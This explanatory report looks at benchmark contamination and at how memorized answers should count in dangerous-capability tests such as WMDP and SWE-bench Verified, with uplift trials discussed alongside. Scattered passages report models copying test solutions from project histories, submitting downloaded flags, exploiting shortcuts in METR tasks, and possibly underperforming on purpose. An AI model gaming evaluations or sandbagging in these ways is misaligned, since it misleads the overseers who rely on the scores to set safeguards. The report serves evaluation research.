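# When memorized hazardous knowledge should count as a dangerous capability

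## How memorized answers distort tests of AI models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text and code. Researchers compare them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Much of the training text comes from the public web, as do many benchmarks, so a model's training data sometimes includes the test. Evaluators call this contamination, and they usually respond by lowering the score or giving it less weight. This is sound practice for most tests, but it is doubtful when a test is meant to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, because a harmful answer that the model memorized may be as useful to an attacker as one it worked out.

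### From the questions to the field

The few hundred questions in a science benchmark matter because they stand for a larger field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes the items of any benchmark as in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items. A report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *New Report* (2026), makes the same point in statistical terms. It separates benchmark accuracy, the share of a benchmark's own questions that a model gets right, from generalized accuracy, the share it would get right across the wider population of similar questions. Most readers of a score want to know the model's generalized accuracy but see only its benchmark accuracy.

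The step from one to the other works only if the model does about as well on the sampled questions as on the rest of the field. Memorized answers break that condition. Suppose a model would get a share *g* of the field right by its own efforts, that a share *c* of the benchmark has leaked into its training data, and that it gets a share *m* of the leaked questions right. Its expected score is then

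(1 − *c*)*g* + *cm*,

which exceeds *g* by *c*(*m* − *g*). A model with a true rate of 40%, a leak of 30% and perfect memory of the leaked part scores 58%. Adding more questions does not help if they leak at the same rate, since the estimate merely settles more firmly on 58%. The same leak would lift a model with a true rate of 90% by only three points, so contamination flatters weak models most and can scramble a ranking.

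*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which one copy of a small open model was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.27% across the six benchmarks, compared with 42.47% for the clean copy. On two of the benchmarks, it also beat a third copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples. On one mathematics contest, however, contamination did not change the score.

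### The leaked exam and the textbook

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data, or within its reach during the test, for instance on a web page the model can open. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives nearly the same definition and adds that contamination leads tests to overstate generalization, which is success on questions or problems that were not in the training data. Recall, by contrast, is producing information stored during training rather than working it out or looking it up.

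A model can do well on a test because it has memorized the answers or because it has memorized the subject. Two students might both score 95% on a university chemistry exam, one by memorizing a leaked paper and its answer key the night before, the other by reading the textbook all term. The first student's mark doesn't predict how she would do on next year's paper. The second student also relied on memory, but she remembers chemistry, and most of it will still be useful next year. An examiner who found out how they had prepared would cancel only the first student's mark.

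The first student's case corresponds to an item leak, in which the training data included the test question and its answer. The second corresponds to source exposure, in which the model trained on the papers, manuals or code that the knowledge comes from, but not on the test question. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call these direct and derivative contamination and distinguish them by whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. If it would have, the case is an item leak, even when the leaked question was reworded or translated; otherwise, it is source exposure. Source exposure is especially likely in fields such as law, clinical genomics and cybersecurity, because experts have to document the right answers publicly before anyone can write a test about them.

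Angulo and colleagues count both cases as contamination, but only when prior access lets the model reach the score by some route other than the ability claimed. If the chemistry exam is presented as a test of chemistry knowledge, reading the textbook is the intended route, but if it is presented as a test of whether a student can derive results from first principles, the textbook is a shortcut too. The scheme is hard to apply consistently. When two outside coders used it to judge what published documents disclosed about contamination, their median agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they differed mostly over when a category applied.

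In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use "memorization" only for near-exact reproduction of a text, which tends to fail when the wording changes slightly. They distinguish it from recall of learned factual associations that survive a paraphrase. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who had never learned the name could not work it out by reasoning, so a rule that discards every remembered answer would discard an entire test of such questions.

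*K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, lists several ways benchmark questions leak into training data: web pages quote them, artificial training data is built from them, and public datasets include the test portion by mistake. The models' developers scanned their training data against 208 benchmarks and removed 88,625 documents. Even in the worst-affected part of the data, only 0.026% of documents were contaminated, but one document can hold many test questions, so this figure doesn't show what share of the questions leaked. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a study that searched very large text collections for benchmark entries, found most of the affected entries word for word with their answers, while others had a rephrased answer or none at all.

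### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Memorized answers should clearly be discounted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 tasks selected from an older benchmark, after software engineers had screened out faulty ones. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. AI developers came to routinely quote the score when they released new models.

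In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults in the benchmark. The first is that some tasks are defective, which is a separate problem from memorization. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The review found material defects in 59.4% of them, mostly hidden tests that reject correct repairs or check for features missing from the task description. That percentage applies only to this hard subset and doesn't measure how many tasks had leaked.

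The other fault was contamination, which the defective tasks helped to expose. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a new parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and approximately the right Django version for its introduction, information that appears in Django's release notes. By the rule given above, this is source exposure, since keeping the benchmark private would not have kept the release notes out of the training data. The discount is still right because the test was supposed to measure whether a model can repair code from a description, and the model had a hint that the description did not contain.

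OpenAI then tested directly for leaked test items. It gave GPT-5 the identifier, description, human-written repair and hidden tests for every task, and had it try to elicit the same details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much task-specific information each model revealed, and another checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given away the answer. All three models reproduced original repairs or exact details of the task text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact repair from a short snippet of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word and named the file and function containing it. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identifier and supplied details of the description and the repair, including line numbers.

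OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the test no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work, and increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It urged other developers to stop reporting the score too. The transcripts show leaks in models from three companies, but not how common the leaks were or how many points they added, and OpenAI gives no figure for either.

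In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each task to a model piece by piece and note when the model produced details it had not yet received. Every model they tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks. They then renamed files and functions and rearranged the code without changing its behavior. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, with the largest drop in a model that they ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. To check that the changes had not simply made the tasks harder, they repeated the test on 110 tasks newer than the model, and the success rate stayed at 17.27%. This control offers some reassurance, but it is limited because it covers only one model, which solved about 19 tasks either way, and a drop in proportion to the earlier one would have been only four or five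 tasks.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, removed the tasks whose repairs had probably been in the training data and recalculated the ten best published results. These fell by 5.2% to 11.8% of their original value, and by 20% or more on tasks that would take a person one to four hours. Some of the overall fall occurred because the remaining tasks were harder on average. The one-to-four-hour tasks made up 42 of the original 500 but 25 of the 174 that remained for most models. That shift accounts for roughly 2.5 of the 4.1 points the top entry lost. Wu and colleagues also found that the loss had shrunk from 42.5% for models of 2023 to 5.2% in 2025, and that models with higher published scores lost less. They infer that the benchmark still tracks real progress, which is a milder verdict than OpenAI's, but both verdicts imply that the published scores are too high.

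Developers have applied it in different ways. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening the test for tasks that showed signs of memorization and excluding them from the headline figure. OpenAI switched to a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later retracted its recommendation of that test in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, having estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' stored histories during the test. This kind of contamination comes from access to the answers during the test, not from memorization. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research group guards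 against it by deleting everything in a project's history that postdates the problem report and by cutting off network access.

### When the remembered answer is the harm

Coding scores affect safety policy as well as marketing. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the benchmark as part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks from its models. At the time, the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. OpenAI says its capability measurements inform decisions about deployment and safety, and flawed measurements can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

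A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Some are sets of exam-style questions, such as the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP. Others are uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they would have. If the result puts a model over a threshold, the developer may have to delay the release, limit who can use the model or block certain requests. Otherwise, the developer can release it without those measures. Wrongly discounting a score on hazardous knowledge is therefore more serious than wrongly discounting a coding score, because the evaluator may clear a model that needed safeguards rather than just underrate a product.

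Suppose a question in such an evaluation requires a laboratory procedure that could cause serious harm, and a model recites it correctly because it was in the training data. By the sampling argument, the answer earns no credit, because it isn't evidence that the model could devise a new procedure or fix a step that failed in an unfamiliar way. But a person who wanted only that procedure would now have it, regardless of how the model would do on other questions.

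## Stating what a dangerous capability result is meant to show

Whether a recited procedure should count depends on what the evaluator wanted to find out. Someone who reads only that a model scored 63% on a test of hazardous biology doesn't know the evaluator's aim, so they can't tell whether memorized answers should count toward the score. The evaluator has to state what the score is meant to show before anyone can sensibly decide how much to lower it for memorization.

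### Four claims a score might support

People use these scores to support at least four claims. The supply claim is that the model can give a user a particular piece of harmful information. The field claim is that the model knows the wider subject the questions come from. The new-problem claim is that the model can solve problems whose solutions were not in its training data. The uplift claim is that a person with the model can do something they could not do without it.

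| Claim | Is recall enough? | Effect of an item leak on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Yes, if the model states the information correctly | None, if the leaked answer is itself the harmful information |
| Field | Yes, if the model remembers the subject and not just the questions | Inflates the score |
| New problem | No | Inflates the score |
| Uplift | Sometimes, depending on the person and their other resources | Unclear, because a score alone doesn't measure uplift |

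Recall is enough for the supply claim because a user who wants a procedure has no reason to care whether the model memorized it or worked it out. But the claim covers only the information the model actually gave. The model also has to produce that information, which many multiple-choice tests don't require. A model may have memorized that the answer to a question is C without being able to write out the facts behind C for someone who doesn't already have the four options.

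For the field claim, it matters whether the model resembles the student with the textbook or the student with the leaked paper, and a public test can make the two very hard to tell apart. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examines MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Five of the six models could reproduce question words and answer options exactly or almost exactly, and their accuracy dropped when the wording changed, most sharply in the subjects with the most contamination. The study concludes that standard benchmark practice cannot separate knowledge from familiarity. A high score on a public test is therefore weak support for the field claim until someone has checked for familiarity, for instance by rewording the questions.

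The usual discount fits the new-problem claim best. An attacker might need help with an experiment that fails in an unfamiliar way, or with a computer network unlike any in the training data, and a memorized answer to a different question won't provide that help. Even an unpublished test question may not be new in the relevant sense. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may need several steps of reasoning to solve the fourth question, while the second may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern to solve the 10,001st. They call this task contamination, and it can occur even if no test question has leaked.

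Whether recall provides uplift depends partly on how hard the information is to find elsewhere. A remembered fact adds little if anyone can find it in a minute with a search engine, but it may add a good deal if the only other source is an obscure paper that a beginner wouldn't know to look for. Someone who has the information may also be unable to use it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the risks and possible safeguards, warns that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict whether someone can complete the work in a laboratory.

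### OpenAI's playbook and the word "generalization"

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI advises independent evaluators on how to test models like its own. Its main recommendation is that evaluation reports should state what claim the evaluator designed the test to support, and how closely the test reflects any broader claim. The playbook sorts claims into three groups: whether a model can plausibly produce a capability, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how models compare under equal conditions.

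This sorting helps an evaluator choose tools and a budget, but it doesn't settle how to treat recall. The supply, field and new-problem claims all belong to the capability group, yet memorized answers count differently in each. The uplift claim doesn't clearly fit any group, because the playbook compares models with each other, while uplift depends on comparing people who have a model with people who don't.

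OpenAI treats contamination as making a score overstate how well the model generalizes, whether the model memorized an answer or found it by browsing. It therefore recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether a model reproduces details of a task before solving it.

That is right for the field and new-problem claims, because both extend beyond the questions on the test. The supply claim covers only the information supplied, so it has no generalization to overstate. If a model finds a harmful procedure on an obscure page and passes it on correctly, the user has it.

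When a claim is about the strongest performance a system can achieve, OpenAI advises evaluators in its playbook to provide the tools that a capable user would reasonably use. Someone planning an attack would reasonably use web search, so an evaluator who follows this advice will turn browsing on and then have to decide whether what the model finds is part of its capability or contamination.

Whether a looked-up answer deserves credit depends on what the model found. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises in which a model proves that it has broken into a system by recovering a hidden string called a flag. NIST searched its records of Cybench attempts for solutions that models had looked up, and identified three instances in which GPT-5 had solved an exercise with a solution from the internet, and one involving o3. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded someone's account of the exercise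 and submitted the flag printed there. The flag is useless outside the exercise, so the answer deserves no credit on any of the four claims. Working instructions for attacking a real system might deserve credit, since the model could pass them to a user.

NIST also explains that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model broke an explicit rule. This principle handles both cases correctly only if the evaluator has stated the intent. A copied flag doesn't count if the evaluator wants to find out whether the model can break into a system, but copied instructions can still count if the evaluator wants to find out whether a user could get attack instructions from the model.

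OpenAI describes a way of reporting that would suit contaminated results, although it was discussing another problem. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete by the time the task would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI advises evaluators to show readers which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that choice. For a test with leaked questions, this would mean publishing the score with and without those questions and saying which claim each score supports.

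### WMDP and the use of proxy questions

The supply claim also requires that the answers be harmful in themselves, and developers of public tests try to make sure that they aren't. The best-known example is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released its 3,668 four-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

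Academics and technical consultants first set out how an attacker might proceed in each area, then wrote questions about knowledge the attacker might need. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. The project dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive material. Outside lawyers helped assess whether the collection complied with US export controls.

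The remaining questions are proxy items, which test knowledge related to a hazard but judged safe to publish. Li and colleagues describe this knowledge as a precursor, neighbor or component of the hazardous knowledge itself. They note that several of the biology topics consist mainly of information that a person with little skill can readily find in routine online sources.

A memorized answer to a WMDP question is therefore not itself a hazard. Someone who extracted all 3,668 answers from a model would only have the answer key to an exam that anyone can download. The score is useful because a model that knows the facts surrounding a hazard probably knows some of the hazardous facts too. This is a field claim, so an item leak should reduce the weight given to the score, as it would for a chemistry exam. Source exposure should not reduce it, because a model that learned the surrounding facts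 from scientific papers may well have learned the hazardous ones from other papers on the same subject.

Li and colleagues tested the connection between the two kinds of knowledge. While writing the benchmark, they removed 122 biology questions because they contained sensitive information and kept them as a private test. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. They then trained the model with a method intended to remove hazardous knowledge. The model's accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its accuracy on the private questions fell to a similar level.

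This is reasonable evidence that the public questions were a good proxy for the private ones in early 2024, although it comes from one model before and after one treatment. They may be a worse proxy now, because they have been available since March 2024 and a newer model could have memorized them without learning anything about the 122 private ones. Its public score would then rise while its private score stayed the same, making the model look more dangerous than it is. An evaluator with access to the private questions could check for that gap.

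Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that one with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of a working plan. If questions leaked, a high score may also reflect memorized answers. Leaks don't make a low score less reassuring, since memorized answers would normally have raised it. A low score could still mislead if the model refused to answer or deliberately did badly.

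The argument for counting recall is much stronger for questions like the 122 that Li and colleagues withheld, because a correct answer to one of them may be part of the harm, wherever the model got it. But evaluators rarely publish such questions, so the questions are less likely to have leaked. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI testing, similarly says that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones that specialists wrote in controlled settings and shared with few people.

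As a result, an evaluator will seldom face a question that has leaked and also asks for something dangerous. If a model answers an unpublished hazardous question correctly, it most likely learned the answer from source material or worked it out, and the supply claim holds in both cases. A correct answer to a leaked WMDP question supplies nothing dangerous. An evaluator would be wrong to defend an inflated WMDP score by saying that recall is dangerous, or to dismiss a correct answer to a withheld hazardous question because the model might have remembered it.

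### How Amazon and Reflection interpreted their scores

Developers' own reports usually treat knowledge scores cautiously. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a large Amazon model against the company's safety policy. The policy's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is based on uplift. A model crosses it if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that goes materially beyond public tools and research, and lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.

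They label WMDP a measure of hazardous-knowledge recall and report it separately from two tests of laboratory procedure. Nova Pro is the model's predecessor.

| Test | Task | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Choose the correct fact | 82% | 84% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Choose the correct fact | 63% | 66% |
| ProtocolQA | Choose the correction for a faulty procedure | 34% | 48% |
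| BioLP-bench | Find and correct a mistake, in the model's own words | 10% | 23% |

The WMDP results alone suggest that the new model knew a lot and had barely improved. On the procedural tests, it still failed more often than not but was improving faster. Neither set of results shows how much the model had memorized. A model that guessed would score about 25% on WMDP and close to nothing on an open-ended test, so the gap between 84% and 23% is partly due to the format. Recall could also help on the procedural tests. ProtocolQA inserts errors into published procedures, and a model that remembered the original text might spot the change without understanding why it mattered.

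Amazon also hired an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, to ask the model 120 questions chosen as indicators of uplift. The firm left out any question that appeared word for word in WMDP. This protects against exact leaks of WMDP questions but not against source exposure. Allowing source exposure is appropriate if the purpose is to find out what information a user could get. Three experts "blind-scored" each response, meaning they didn't know each other's scores and possibly didn't know the response's origin either.

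The model answered 78 of the 120 questions directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. This is much better evidence for the supply claim than a WMDP score, because the model had to write the information out and experts judged whether it was right. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" for crossing the biological threshold, and Amazon judged the model safe to release. The two conclusions are compatible if the threshold concerns uplift, since a model can supply accurate information without enabling a non-expert to use it. However, the exercise didn't measure what non-experts could do with the answers, so it left the uplift claim largely untested.

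Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also separates hazardous knowledge from the ability to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, and rates biological knowledge as the higher risk. Its knowledge rating reflects both what models know and how readily they refuse, so it is harder to match to a single claim. The lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested needed stronger safeguards for biological and chemical risks, and said further claims would require detailed threat modeling.

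Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers Beam, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Beam scored 62.4% on the chemistry part of WMDP, where the models in the comparison ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection obtained the score by checking which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. Beam didn't have to write an answer, so the result can't show that it would supply the information to a user. Reflection acknowledges that a higher score would not by itself demonstrate an ability to help make chemical weapons.

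It then concludes, based partly on an outside evaluation, that Beam's chemical knowledge is comparable to that of other open models and remains at the level of general, publicly available science. The WMDP score gives some support to the comparison, provided that leaks didn't favor some models over others. It can't support the claim about public science. Li and colleagues removed the sensitive material from WMDP, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model knew more than is easily available in the public literature.

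Beam's biology results are more striking. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems but excludes explicitly hazardous material, it scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for human experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, it scored 61%, the highest of 13 models, against an expert reference score of 31%. These results are relevant to the field claim and suggest that Beam has a good deal of practical knowledge. But it ranked eleventh of 13 on both tasks that required multi-step DNA design with software tools, scoring 82.1% and 27.9%.

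Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, another open model. Nobody did any laboratory work. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged that the trial was too small for a statistically significant result.

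The many zeros are mildly reassuring, but the trial had no group working without a model, so it can't show how much either model adds to a person's other resources. It does provide weak evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3, which is the kind of comparison Reflection's policy calls for. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning no material change in the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. Amazon and Reflection both reached reassuring verdicts by treating knowledge scores as limited evidence, rather than by arguing that their models had merely memorized the answers.

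### A test with 60 leaked questions

In this invented example, one set of answers gives different results for different claims. A developer tests a model on 200 questions about laboratory work in a hazardous field. A search of the training data finds 60 of the questions together with their answers. The model gets 57 of those 60 right and 70 of the other 140. Experts who had not seen the questions average 55%.

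| Figure | How it arises | Claim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| 63.5% | 127 correct out of 200 | Supply, if the answers are harmful in themselves and the model wrote them out |
| 50% | 70 correct out of 140 unleaked questions | Field; also new-problem, if the questions can't be answered from stored knowledge |
| 55% | Average of the experts | None by itself; a yardstick for the field claim |

The raw score is 13.5 points higher than the score on the unleaked questions. If the leaked questions were no easier than the rest, the model would have answered about 30 of them correctly without the leak, so the leak accounts for roughly 27 correct answers. A developer making the field claim should remove those 27 answers as an error. For the supply claim, they may be additional harmful information that a user could obtain, but if the questions are proxies like those in WMDP, the model has only memorized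 test answers.

The experts' 55% should be compared with the model's 50%, because neither the experts nor the model had seen those questions in advance. The model appears to outperform the experts on the raw score only because of the leak. However, the expert average matters little for the supply claim. Someone looking for one particular procedure needs the model to get that procedure right, regardless of how many of the other 199 questions a typical expert could answer.

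None of the figures measures uplift, because nobody in the example tried to do anything with the model's help. The developer would need an uplift study to support a claim about uplift.

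## Finding out whether a model remembers the question or the knowledge

In the 200-question example, the developer knows that 60 questions leaked and that the model got 57 of them right, but not whether the model would give the same information to someone who asked in different words. An evaluator can test this by asking about the same material in another way, as an examiner might with a student suspected of memorizing a leaked paper. Six checks are useful for this, and each removes something that could have led the model to the right answer even if it lacked the knowledge.

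| Check | What the model no longer has |
|---|---|
| Show the answer options without the question | The question |
| Shuffle the options | The usual position and letter of the right answer |
| Reword the question | The original wording |
| Ask for a free answer | The options |
| Ask about the same fact from another direction | The order in which the training text stated the fact |
| Ask for the fact's use in a new case | Any text that already works out that case |

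Hiding the question and shuffling the options take little work, because a short program can do both for the whole test. The later checks need people to write new questions and experts to mark the answers, so an evaluator may only be able to run them on a sample.

### Unleaked questions as a control

A new format can make a question harder even if the model never memorized it. A reworded question may be less clear than the original, and writing a free answer is harder than choosing among four options. An evaluator should therefore run every check on unleaked questions too. Only the extra fall in accuracy on the leaked questions is evidence of memorization. If accuracy falls 30 points on the leaked questions and 10 on the others, the new format probably accounts for 10 points and memory of the questions for about 20. Chen and colleagues used the same reasoning when they rearranged the code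 in SWE-bench Verified and then made the same kind of changes to tasks newer than the model.

The subtraction is only approximate because a model usually starts with a higher score on leaked questions, so that score can drop further. The two groups should also be similar in subject and difficulty. Otherwise, a new format may affect scores on the leaked questions differently for reasons unrelated to the leak.

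A developer can search its training data to see which of the questions appear there. Outside evaluators rarely have that access, but they can write new questions or use ones published after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

### Changing the options and the wording

A model that sees four options and no question should be right about 25% of the time. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three open models only the answer options for the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons. The models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%. Simply choosing the longest option every time scored 46%.

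Llama 3.3, the best of the three models, probably found clues in the answer options rather than remembering the questions, because its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. A high score without the questions therefore shows that a test has shortcuts. It suggests a leak only if the model does better on the options of leaked questions than on those of comparable unleaked ones.

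All three models chose correctly on the same 405 questions, or 32% of the test. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 14%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and treated the remaining 868 as a more robust test. This is a sensible precaution, but it may discard some questions that test real knowledge. One of their examples offers one true and three false statements about a textbook topic in biology. A model that knew the topic could probably pick the true one without seeing the question.

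Shuffling the answer options catches a model that has memorized "the answer is C". Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, used this method in VENOM, a set of tests of what models know about drugs, explosives and firearms, and financial fraud. They asked each multiple-choice question three times with the options in a different order, and counted it as correct only if the model was right every time. Blind guessing would get 1.6% of questions correct by this standard. Four models asked for a direct answer got 46% to 62% correct.

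With a looser standard of one correct answer out of three, the rates rose to 82–84%. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign of considerable latent knowledge. However, blind guessing meets the looser standard 58% of the time, and a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would reach 83%, so the stricter figure is safer to use. Neither figure rules out an item leak, because a model that has memorized the text of the right option can find it in any position.

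Rewording the question is the most direct test of whether the model needs the original text. The test works best if the evaluator also rewords the answer options, since otherwise the model may recognize the right one. A subject expert should confirm that the new version tests the same fact and is no harder. One new version per question is weak evidence, because a particular phrase can cause a model to answer incorrectly. Nwadike and colleagues point to earlier work on school mathematics that replaced a fixed set of problems with many controlled variants.

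A correct answer to a reworded question shows that the model remembers more than the exact text, but it doesn't show where the model learned the fact. The model may have learned it from the leaked question, just as a student can learn some chemistry from a stolen answer key.

### Free answers and harmful-sounding answers

An open-ended answer is closer to what a user would get. VENOM includes open-ended questions, and Yan and colleagues score the answers by the share of expected keywords they contain. The four models produced 17% to 28% of the keywords, depending on the model and the prompt. The models also judged statements true or false, and were right 62% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

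The models were evidently better at recognizing a right answer than at writing one. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because multiple-choice questions are scored all-or-nothing while open-ended answers can earn partial credit. Keyword scoring also gives no credit for a synonym or a refusal. Some questions come from underground manuals and forums, so a model could lose credit for a correct answer if the source was wrong. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models' grasp of this knowledge was limited and inconsistent. That conclusion applies to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models, all now old, but the method can be used on newer ones.

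VENOM also tests the people and programs that mark free-text answers. Much research on misuse counts "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers often count a jailbreak as successful if another model judges the response harmful. Yan and colleagues suspected that these judges were reacting to tone. They wrote 50 harmful questions and answers, then replaced the facts with made-up content but kept the malicious tone. Four models then judged the results using five published marking schemes.

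Even when the answers contained none of the real information, 13 of the 20 combinations of model and scheme flagged more than 80% of them as successful jailbreaks. One scheme flagged at least 98% with every model. The judges also disagreed about answers that still contained all the harmful information.

A count of harmful-sounding answers is poor evidence for the supply claim, because a model that invents procedures could look as dangerous as one that remembers them. An expert, or a judge with a reliable answer key, has to check whether the answers are correct.

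### Why a model may store a fact but not produce it

Research on earlier models suggests that a model that fails a reworded or open-ended question may still know the answer. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text from what came before. If the training text always names a treaty and then the town where diplomats signed it, the model gets practice at going from the treaty to the town, but little at the reverse.

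Berglund and colleagues described the consequence in 2023. A model can answer a question in one direction but fail it in reverse, which became known as the reversal curse. Nwadike and colleagues cite the finding in their 2026 guide as a reason not to treat every correct recall as memorization of a text. Newer models may be less prone to it, but the fifth check is still worth running because a correct answer in the unfamiliar direction is good evidence that the model isn't just continuing a remembered sentence.

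A wrong answer to the reversed question is much weaker evidence of ignorance. It also matters little for the supply claim if a user would ask in the familiar direction. Someone who asks where the diplomats signed the treaty gets the right town, and doesn't need the model to name the treaty when given the town.

The prompt can also change a model's score. When Yan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to reason before answering, it produced 27% of the expected keywords instead of 17%. The same request lowered multiple-choice accuracy by about three to six points in all four models. The models' stored information was the same under either prompt, so an evaluator who tries only one prompt learns only the minimum a model can produce, and a persistent user may get more.

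A developer's later training can also hide knowledge without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and tends to add a thin "wrapper" that makes them seem changed. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* fit this account. Biology knowledge that the team had suppressed after the main training returned easily, while models that had never been trained on the material still lacked it under the same conditions.

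A model that gives a correct free-response answer can supply the information, but a failure shows only that this way of asking didn't work. When the information is hazardous, evaluators should see several failures with varied prompts before assuming that the model doesn't have it.

### Using the fact in a new case

In the last check, the model has to apply the fact to a situation that no training text describes. A model that has learned that water boils at a lower temperature in thin air should be able to work out how cooking times change on an invented planet with half the Earth's air pressure, but a model that has only memorized the sentence may not.

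If the model succeeds, this check directly supports the new-problem claim, which none of the other checks does. But the case must be new, not just another example of a type that was common in the training data. If the model fails, the supply claim stands, because the user can still get the fact and may be able to apply it without help.

On hazardous subjects, a full answer to the check could be a plan for causing harm. Yan and colleagues avoided this by giving models harmless tasks with the same structure as harmful ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the four models' answers to 150 such tasks, scoring them between 0.84 and 0.86 out of 1 for completeness and between 0.70 and 0.72 for logical coherence. The researchers infer that the models have strong potential for misuse.

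The harmless tasks test only planning, and VENOM's knowledge questions test only recall of the dangerous facts. A model could do reasonably well on both and still be unable to use the facts in a plan, especially when it can recall only a quarter of the relevant details.

### Deep Ignorance and its filtered models

Evaluators normally have to infer from a model's answers what it learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues controlled what their models learned by training several from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained one on the full text, about 550 billion tokens (word fragments), and the others on versions without most of the material on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. They released the results in August 2025 and published a conference version, *Deep Ignorance*, in 2026.

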